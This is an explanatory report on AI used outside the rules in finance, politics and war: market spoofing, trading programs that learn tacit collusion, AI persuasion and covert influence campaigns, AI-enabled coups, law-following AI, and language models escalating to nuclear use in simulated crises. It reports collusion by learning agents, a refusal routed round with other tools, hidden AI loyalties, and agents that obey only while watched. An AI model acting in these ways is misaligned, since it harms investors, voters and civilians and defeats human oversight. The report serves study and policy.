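Spoofing means placing orders you intend to cancel, to mislead other traders. Someone who wants to buy cheaply first places large sell orders slightly above the current price. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. The spoofer buys, then cancels the sell orders. A program can keep moving the false orders as the price changes, so that hardly anyone fills them.

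Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, used such a program on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash". That afternoon the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. That September the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published a joint account that focused on an investment company. At 2:32 p.m. the company had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

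Their account did not mention Sarao. British police arrested him in 2015, nearly five years after the crash, at the request of American prosecutors. The prosecutors said his false orders on the day of the crash made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the same futures market. He had made about $880,000. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

How much Sarao contributed to the crash is disputed. The CFTC argued that his orders helped create an extreme imbalance between buyers and sellers, which was one of the conditions for the crash. But he switched off the program at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall, and he had spoofed on many other days without causing a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin later concluded from the trading data that the large sale and the unsettled market could explain the crash, and that Sarao's spoofing was very unlikely to have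 caused it. He may have made a fragile market slightly worse, but the evidence doesn't show that he was the main cause of the crash.

American law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before anyone trades on it. Honest traders also cancel orders all the time, so prosecutors must prove that intent. In 2015 they won the first criminal conviction under this law, against the trader Michael Coscia, partly because the programmer who had built his software testified about what Coscia had asked for. The pattern of his trades also helped the prosecution. On one exchange, about 36 per cent of his small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08 per cent of his large ones. The case against Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built software for Sarao, ended in 2019, when prosecutors dropped it after the jury could not agree.

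A program that learns by trial and error could make intent much harder to prove. If it learns that placing and cancelling large orders raises its profit, prosecutors may have no instruction to show a jury. The pattern of trades would be evidence of what the program did, but not of what its owner wanted. This is less of a problem under British and EU rules because they define manipulation partly by its effect, such as giving a false signal about demand. No regulator seems to have reported an AI agent that taught itself to manipulate a real market.

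### Collusion without an agreement

Traders who know more than the rest of the market can make more money if they all buy less. Suppose two of them know that a share is worth $12 more than its usual price, and that each share bought raises the price by $1. If each buys four shares, the price rises by $8 and each makes $16. If each buys three, the price rises by only $6 and each makes $18. But if one buys four while the other buys three, the first makes $20 and the second $15. Each is therefore tempted to buy four, and competition normally leads both to do so. If they trade repeatedly, though, a trader who expects the other to retaliate has a reason to keep buying three, because switching to four gains $2 once and then loses $2 in every later round in which both buy four.

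*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether trading programs would learn such restraint by themselves. In its simulated market, several programs know an asset's true value in each round and choose how much to trade. Other participants trade at random or follow a fixed rule, and a market maker sets the price. The programs cannot communicate, and they remember only the previous round's price and value. They still learned to earn more than they would have under competition, in two different ways.

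When there is little random trading and prices respond weakly to information, the programs learn to trade aggressively for a while whenever the price moves too far from its collusive level. Such a move probably means that one of them has traded more than its share. The aggressive trading reduces everyone's profits, so each program does better by holding back. Heavy random trading would hide the extra trades, and the strategy would not work.

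In noisier markets, the programs collude because they learn badly. They use Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of how well each action pays and updates it after each try:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest result

The latest result includes the profit just made and the estimated value of the position that follows. The forgetting rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones. Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 8, and the program has estimated both correctly. Aggressive trading then has an unlucky round and loses 40. If α is 0.1, its estimate falls to 5, and the program switches to cautious trading. It rarely tries aggressive trading again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky result distorts the estimate for less time, because the program keeps using the strategy and corrects the estimate. If α is 0.01, the same loss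 lowers the estimate only to 9.5, and the program keeps trading aggressively. Dou and colleagues call this kind of collusion "artificial stupidity" and found that profits from it rise with the forgetting rate.

When every program makes this mistake, they all trade cautiously and benefit, while other investors get worse prices. A faulty system can therefore be more profitable than a good one, as long as its competitors have the same fault. When Dou and colleagues let the programs choose how sophisticated their learning should be, the programs tended to settle on less advanced versions.

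The main simulations gave every program the same algorithm and settings, which makes collusion easier. Real trading systems may not use Q-learning, and Dou and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. The evidence is stronger for ordinary markets, where research they cite links pricing algorithms to higher prices for real products. Nobody has shown the same for AI traders in a real financial market.

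In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement and questions how it can exist without agreement or intent. The point about the word is fair, and informed traders in ordinary markets also hold back to avoid revealing what they know. But Dou and colleagues measure the extra profit against a competitive outcome that already includes this caution, and other investors lose the same amount whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

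Brown's question is also the legal problem, because American antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, and these programs make none. One proposal that Dou and colleagues discuss would define collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps prices up. This would cover the price trigger, but not programs that merely learn badly, because they never punish one another. Regulators could instead ask whether a firm knew from its own tests that its program earned collusive profits and used it anyway. Knowingly using such a program would resemble recklessness, which might be easier to prove than an agreement.

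### What regulators have seen and what they fear

Financial firms already use AI agents widely, but few let them trade. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, published a survey of 196 firms. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that answered in full, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Of these, 80 per cent used agents to support human decisions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). 46 per cent had agents that could act within set limits, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to carry out trades or start payments,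 even counting future plans.

Some of the largest firms are also limiting how they use AI. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which summarises *Financial Times* reporting, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that don't let AI decide trades.

Surveys elsewhere found somewhat more. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited one in which 5 per cent of asset managers let AI make investment recommendations or trades autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their local firms in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30 per cent used AI agents and another 25 per cent were testing them, including for some trading-related work, with varying human involvement.

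These figures describe what firms told their regulators, so they would not include an employee who quietly uses an AI agent against company policy. They also cover AI agents, not the simpler programs that have sent orders without human approval for decades, as Knight's did.

Most of the dangers regulators discuss have not yet happened. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In November 2026 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also warned of collusion and a loss of liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, feared that agents could move deposits out of a bank faster than it could respond (EconoTimes, 2026,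 *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*). The Bank's committee believes that agents have only limited use in systemically important functions so far. It is studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets through Project Logos, a project with the Bank for International Settlements.

### Is finance more disciplined than other fields?

The survey results are good evidence that it is. Regulated firms could give agents more freedom but mostly choose not to. They have their own money at risk, and capital rules require banks to put up more. If the owners of the fund in the earlier example had to provide $50 million instead of $10 million, they would bear the whole loss and would do better without the system.

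Regulators also call for specific controls. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to limit the risks of sending orders to exchanges. The rule is meant to protect other traders and the financial system as well as the broker, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC fines Knight Capital 12 million*. American regulators have been asking banks how they limit AI agents, track their decisions and shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setter, advised firms to define when an agent must ask for human approval, depending on the risk. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the board also dropped a suggestion to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", because agents reason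 differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

Such controls work best against fast failures. In the flash crash, the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. But the market access rule already applied to Knight in 2012, and the firm's controls were still inadequate. A kill switch would have stopped its orders but not undone the billions of dollars of trades it had already made. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that a simple switch would be enough for AI strategies that span several markets, since people might not understand the strategies well enough to unwind them. Stopping one half of a trade can leave a firm exposed to a loss the other half was meant to cover.

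Knight's failure also hit only one firm. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24 per cent of firms said they understood such systems well. A faulty update could cause the same error at many firms at once, and capital that covers one firm's mistake might not be enough if they all have to sell together.

The risk of losses does little to deter a firm from market manipulation, because successful manipulation makes money. JPMorgan had ample capital and an extensive compliance department, yet in 2020 it agreed to pay $920 million over about eight years of spoofing by its traders. Trading records helped investigators prove such cases, but the process was slow. The FCA hopes to work faster and is building an AI agent to monitor around 9,000 small trading firms. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports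 that the regulator will use a billion rows of data a day to detect market abuse.

Collusion by learning programs would escape most of these controls. It produces steady profits, so it doesn't use up capital or give anyone a reason to press the kill switch. An audit trail would show each program trading on its own, without messaging competitors. Regulators might detect the collusion by running firms' programs against one another in a simulated market, with different random trades each time, and comparing their profits with those expected under competition. Firms would have to hand over their most valuable software for such a test.

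A bank's internal controls also don't apply to someone like Sarao, who had no compliance department or risk manager. A person in his position today could connect an open-weight model to a brokerage account. The broker would still have to cap the size of the orders, which limits the damage from a runaway program. But a cap doesn't show whether the customer intends to trade or is placing orders to mislead others.

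## How do political actors use AI outside the rules?

Campaigns, covert foreign operators and governments in power can all use AI to gain political influence, but the law constrains each of them differently. A campaign has a candidate, donors and consultants whom a regulator can find, and it can lose votes over a scandal. A foreign operator works behind false accounts and usually lives where the target country's police can't make arrests, so it has more to fear from companies closing its accounts than from a court. A government commands the police and can often change the law.

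Much political use of AI is legal, though an AI company's terms can be stricter than the law. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies, for example, prohibited political campaigning. A campaign that ignored them would risk losing its account, but it could switch to an open-weight model.

### How well AI persuades

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a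 control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the position (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, but it did not significantly improve their results.

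The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. With the limit, the AI also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

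Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. An AI that invents facts is therefore much less of a problem for a campaigner than for a trader, who loses money by acting on a false number. A false statistic mostly harms voters, though it can embarrass the campaign if a journalist publishes the conversation.

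In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI by about 21 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, although the sums were small.

### From an experiment to an election

A shift of 13 points in an experiment does not mean that 13 per cent of voters would change sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 33 still opposes the position. Of those who began as opponents, 48 per cent did end up in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people. But these conversations were about single policies, and many voters have held their views about parties and candidates for years.

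In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' support for candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters less than 2 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, at around 10 points.

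Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the effect of human persuaders or the effect on donations.

The largest difference is probably reach, because the researchers paid people to have these conversations. In a hypothetical election with a million voters, a campaign might persuade 2 per cent of them to complete such a conversation, and one in 20 of those might change sides. The campaign would gain 1,000 votes, or 0.1 per cent of the electorate. If the effect faded before polling day as much as it did in the experiment, the campaign would keep about 150, and an opponent with an equally good chatbot could cancel those out. A powerful effect on individuals may therefore hardly change a result, though even a small effect could decide a very close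 election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

### Covert operations and AI swarms

Automated political accounts are older than language models. The Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) says bots posted about a fifth of political tweets during the 2016 American election and a third during that year's Brexit vote, mostly repeating slogans. A language model lets each account write its own posts and reply to people.

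In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts for political clients in several countries. Claude wrote posts and decided when each account should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of the accounts' posts went viral.

OpenAI reported similar results that June, after closing accounts linked to operations in China, Russia, Iran and the Philippines. A Russian operation that supported the far-right AfD party before Germany's 2025 election had an account on X with about 27,000 followers, but fewer than 2,000 people subscribed to its Telegram channel. Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigations, said that AI had not generally brought the operations more engagement.

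A case that OpenAI published in February 2026 shows the limits of a supplier's refusal. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. The campaign seems to have attracted little attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that covert operators are now reportedly also using AI to hold conversations with members of the public. This is closer to what worked in the researchers' experiments, but each conversation reaches only one person.

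These cases may understate the problem, because they include only the ones investigators caught. Follower counts could overstate it, since some followers may be bots too. None of the reports measured whether an operation changed any votes.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect a more capable tool, swarms of AI agents that work together and imitate how real communities behave. Each account would keep its own personality and memory, and the swarm would learn which messages worked. The swarm would mainly create a false impression that many independent people agree. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a swarm might influence them even if its arguments don't persuade them. Schroeder and colleagues do not think this outcome is inevitable.

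Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) had already argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that such fears about generative AI were overblown. They point out that there is far more false content than anyone reads, and that its influence is limited mostly by demand. Producing more of it, or better versions, should therefore change little. This is a strong argument against worrying about the volume of false articles, but a weaker one against worrying about a swarm, because a swarm's message is that many people support something.

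Poor reliability is another limit. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes AI swarms as a plausible near-future development and suggests that a shortage of training data in some languages may hold back fully autonomous operations. Native speakers notice when a model writes their language badly. Because the accounts in a swarm are coordinated, a mistake by one may also lead investigators to all the others. But a foreign operator who loses a thousand accounts can usually open more, and rarely faces arrest.

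### The New Hampshire robocall

Prosecutors had a much better chance against Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, because he admitted he was behind a robocall that used AI to imitate President Joe Biden's voice. Thousands of voters received the call on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. It used Biden's catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and, prosecutors alleged, suggested that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

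According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Kramer wrote the script and hired an acquaintance to clone the voice. He made the calls appear to come from the number of a well-known local political figure who had nothing to do with the scheme. Another company then passed the calls to Lingo Telecom, which transmitted them. Kramer later said that the operation had cost him about $500 and that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

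The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, fined Kramer $6 million that September. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) relies on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, a law against misleading caller identification, so the false phone number mattered more to the case than the false voice. Kramer had not placed the calls, but the FCC also holds people responsible if they are closely enough involved. WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought.

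In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, though he had admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had initially faced more than two dozen charges (Fortune, 2024). At trial he argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict does not establish that such calls are legal, but it suggests that prosecutors can struggle to apply an old election law to a new kind of deception, even when they know who did it.

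Five months later, a federal judge ordered Kramer, who had not appeared in court, to pay $22,500 to three voters in a lawsuit brought by the League of Women Voters. The Associated Press's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* reports that he said he would pay neither this sum nor the FCC's fine, which was 12,000 times what he had spent. The authorities did get a settlement from a phone company that needed to stay in business.

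### Why a later penalty cannot repair a vote

Full payment would not have restored any lost votes. The FCC issued its fine eight months after the primary, and the jury reached its verdict after 17 months. Ballots are secret and people stay at home for many reasons, so nobody can correct a result for the effect of a false call. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, so the call evidently did not change the winner. After a closer vote, a court might have to choose between accepting a doubtful result and ordering a new election.

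Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok for Călin Georgescu, who had unexpectedly come first. Romanians voted again in May 2025, with Georgescu barred from standing. Annulment removes a tainted result, but it also discards millions of honest votes. If courts annulled elections readily, someone who expected to lose could stage obvious interference to get a second chance.

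Sponsors who can't be traced have even less to fear than Kramer. Suppose that a fake video costs $500 to make and the fine is $6 million, but the authorities identify only one sponsor in 1,000 and collect a tenth of the fine. The expected penalty is

0.001 × 0.1 × $6,000,000 = $600

Raising the fine twentyfold would bring this to $12,000, which is still very little for a party seeking national office. Voters can punish a candidate who lies to them only if they know who is responsible, and they may blame the wrong side.

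Tracing the work to a contractor may not be enough to penalize the client. In 2017 the FCC invited public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. According to the Belfer Center, it received 22 million comments, perhaps half of them under stolen identities. New York's attorney general later found that broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million fake comments. Three marketing firms paid $4.4 million in 2021, more than three years after the repeal. The broadband companies paid no penalty, because the attorney general found no evidence that they had known about the fraud.

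### Governments that no longer need people to obey

A government that ignores elections still needs people to carry out its orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of officials and soldiers. A leader would then need far fewer people to cooperate, and those who refused could no longer bring the state to a halt.

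AI could help political actors seize power in at least three ways. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone who helps build AI systems could give them a loyalty that stays hidden as the army and other institutions adopt them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover, for instance by developing weapons or finding ways around legal limits.

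AI may also make obedience more uniform. Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if 20 commanders all obey, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all 20 obey about 12 per cent of the time. If they were replaced by 20 copies of one AI model with the same 10 per cent chance of refusing, the copies would probably all make the same choice, so the order would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Real commanders influence one another, and some coups can survive a few refusals, but the loss of independent decisions would still matter.

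A leader who relied on such systems would also run a risk, because an AI that failed or acted outside its instructions could ruin the coup or leave the leader without control of the forces involved. Leaders who are secure in office have good reason to avoid that risk, but one who expects to go to prison after losing an election may think it worth taking. No government has yet automated enough of its administration and armed forces for a takeover of this kind.

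### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose building AI agents that work loyally for their users but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do their users more harm than good. The risk of prison or of losing their savings can deter human officials from obeying an illegal order, but it does not deter an AI agent. Nor would a henchman testify against its employer in return for a lighter sentence.

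O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by withholding medicine. The prisoner can sue the warden under American civil-rights law. If an AI agent running the prison did the same, it would not be a "person" the prisoner could sue, and the state may be immune. The prisoner could lose their eyesight and have no legal remedy. They therefore want governments to test agents before giving them sensitive work, and to deploy only those that reach a minimum score for obeying the law. Courts could also cancel official decisions made by AI henchmen, and the government's AI chips could be designed to run only certified agents.

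Checks before deployment matter more for governments than for companies, because governments are harder to sue. At an August 2025 workshop of more than 40 scholars in Cambridge, participants disagreed about how well liability would control private users of AI, but few disputed that it would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

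A harder question is whose interpretation of the law AI agents should follow. An American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If agents must accept them, a president could declare an illegal order legal and the agents would carry it out. If agents follow their own predictions of what a court would decide, they have little to base those predictions on for the many questions that never reach a court. A single judge might also be able to change the behaviour of every government agent at once, so *Law-Following AI* suggests sending such disputes to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

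The proposal also depends on technology that may not be reliable enough. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts much of the legal reasoning but doubts that current training methods can make AI systems keep obeying the law. An agent might behave well while evaluators are watching and break the law once oversight weakens, in which case a test before deployment would certify a system it was meant to exclude.

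A dictatorship intent on breaking the law would not install AI agents that refuse to help, but most governments contain several actors with different plans. A legislature can require the executive to use such agents, and a lawful government can adopt the requirement before a less scrupulous one takes office. The new leader would then have to replace or retrain the agents, which takes time and needs technicians who might refuse or alert the public. The requirement would also stop local abuses, such as the warden's, that the national government never wanted.

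How long this protection lasts depends on other institutions. A leader who controls the legislature can repeal the requirement or legalize what the agents would otherwise refuse to do. A leader who controls only the executive could secretly run an open-weight model retrained not to refuse, and inspectors would have to find it. Law-following agents could make an illegal seizure of power slower and more visible, but judges, legislators and soldiers would still have to act to stop it.

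## Do armed forces field AI they cannot rely on?

Armed forces have a strong reason to want reliable weapons, because a faulty one can kill its users. But they have still fielded faulty weapons that offered an advantage over the enemy. In October 1944 the American submarine Tang fired its last torpedo at a Japanese ship. The torpedo steered itself, but it turned in a circle and sank the Tang, killing 78 of the crew. The US Navy kept using the model, which was electric and left no trail of bubbles for the enemy to see.

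The usual argument for accepting errors from AI is speed. Suppose a warship's missile defence can fire automatically or wait for an officer's approval. Automatic fire stops 90 per cent of incoming missiles but also shoots at one in 1,000 harmless aircraft. Waiting for approval avoids those errors but stops only 50 per cent of the missiles. In a battle with 100 missiles and 900 harmless aircraft in range, automatic fire prevents 40 more hits than waiting and brings down about one harmless aircraft. In a peaceful period with one missile and 100,000 harmless aircraft, it prevents 0.4 more hits on average and brings down about 100 aircraft. An error rate that makes sense to accept in the battle would therefore be disastrous in peacetime.

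Officers sometimes make this mistake too, contrary to the example's assumption. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they mistook for a fighter jet, killing all 290 people on board.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. In the table below, states A and B each decide whether to field an autonomous weapon. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

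| | B holds back | B fields the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A fields the weapon | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by fielding the weapon whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B fields the weapon, A gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both field the weapon and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Unreliability can change this. Suppose accidents cost any state that fields the weapon 1.5. Fielding it alone is then worth 2.5, and fielding it alongside the other state is worth 0.5. Each state now prefers to hold back if the other does, but to field the weapon if the other does. If A believes that B will field it with probability q, A does better by holding back when

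3(1 − q) > 2.5(1 − q) + 0.5q

or when q is below 50 per cent. A dangerous weapon can therefore keep two states out of a race, as long as each has some way of knowing what the other is doing.

This restraint fails if B ignores the accidents, for instance because they mostly kill foreigners. B then fields the weapon whatever A does, and A does better by fielding it too, even though A takes the accidents seriously.

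### Target selection in Gaza

The most detailed public account of an army using AI despite known errors concerns Israel. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call what six Israeli intelligence officers had told him about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The officers said it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants at its peak.

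According to the officers, the army began to rely on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found 90 per cent of them correct. The 10 per cent error rate is the army's own measurement, reported by anonymous officers, and outsiders have not been able to check it. If it held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Those wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that a militant had once owned.

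The army could also set the threshold score at which someone became a suspect. A lower threshold yields more targets and usually more errors, so an error rate measured at one threshold may not hold at another.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, while spending 20 minutes on each would take more than 12,000 hours. A 20-second check can catch only the most obvious mistakes, but careful checking would have removed much of the speed that made the system attractive.

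The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify or predict who is a militant, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target individually. Nobody outside the army can settle the dispute without its records. Some of the alleged harm had little to do with AI and came from a decision that a more accurate system would not have changed. The officers said that in the first weeks commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant.

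### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI is often more reliable than the alternative. Most small attack drones need a radio link to a pilot, and both armies jam these links. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on the video feed, and software then steers the drone over the last few hundred metres even if the link fails.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the higher rate, a unit would need on average fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Her figures do not come from a controlled trial, and they do not measure how often drones attack the wrong target. With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target, so the software's main errors are losing it or drifting to something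 nearby.

Drones that choose their own targets could make worse mistakes, but the evidence that armies use them is thinner. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out some attacks without human control. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Neither source was disinterested, since Saker was selling a product and Ukraine was at war with Russia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists believe that such drones have attacked in some conflicts, though no army has introduced them widely.

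Armies can keep human control despite jamming. Both sides also fly drones that trail a long optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and is immune to jamming. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, so autonomy remains attractive for longer flights.

### Armed groups

Armed groups have used cheap drones for years. The Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, but people steered them. There seems to be little public evidence that such groups have used drones that pick their own targets.

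The most cited case is from Libya. A UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that forces allied with the Libyan government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against the retreating fighters of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that these drones could attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had done so in Libya or had killed anyone. The manufacturer said that an operator must approve each attack.

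Groups with enough drone pilots have little need for autonomy until their enemies start jamming the drones. After that, guidance software would be much easier to get than a missile, because people can copy it. Few of the errors that trouble an army's lawyers would deter these groups. For example, a group that attacks both civilians and soldiers would care little if a drone confused the two.

### Language models in simulated crises

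Bad advice from AI to a head of government could do more damage than a stray drone. Nuclear crises are rare, so researchers have used simulations to find out how language models behave in them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of one model each led an imaginary country for 14 days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting points, one of which involved no conflict.

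The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. In the scenario that started peacefully, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in 0.2 per cent of its actions, and GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, in about 7 per cent. All these models are now obsolete, but the effect of safety training still matters because people can often remove that training from an open-weight model.

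Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that better instructions can prevent much of this escalation. They repeated the peaceful scenario with a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B. Lowering its temperature (a setting that controls how random its output is) from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. In a separate test, instructing the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks, although there had been only about six in the ten original runs.

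These remedies cost nothing, but they work only for users who want restraint. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals. A commander might care about this, because a later experiment suggests that restraint can lead to defeat. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of the eight against other models.

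All three models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games, from 64 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 86 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. None ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing.

Payne also built unreliability into the game through accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the top of the scale. If a real weapon fired by mistake in a crisis, the other side would likewise see the attack but not the fault.

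Some of the aggression may come from the assigned roles, because Payne's instructions gave one of the leaders a risk-tolerant style. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain all of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

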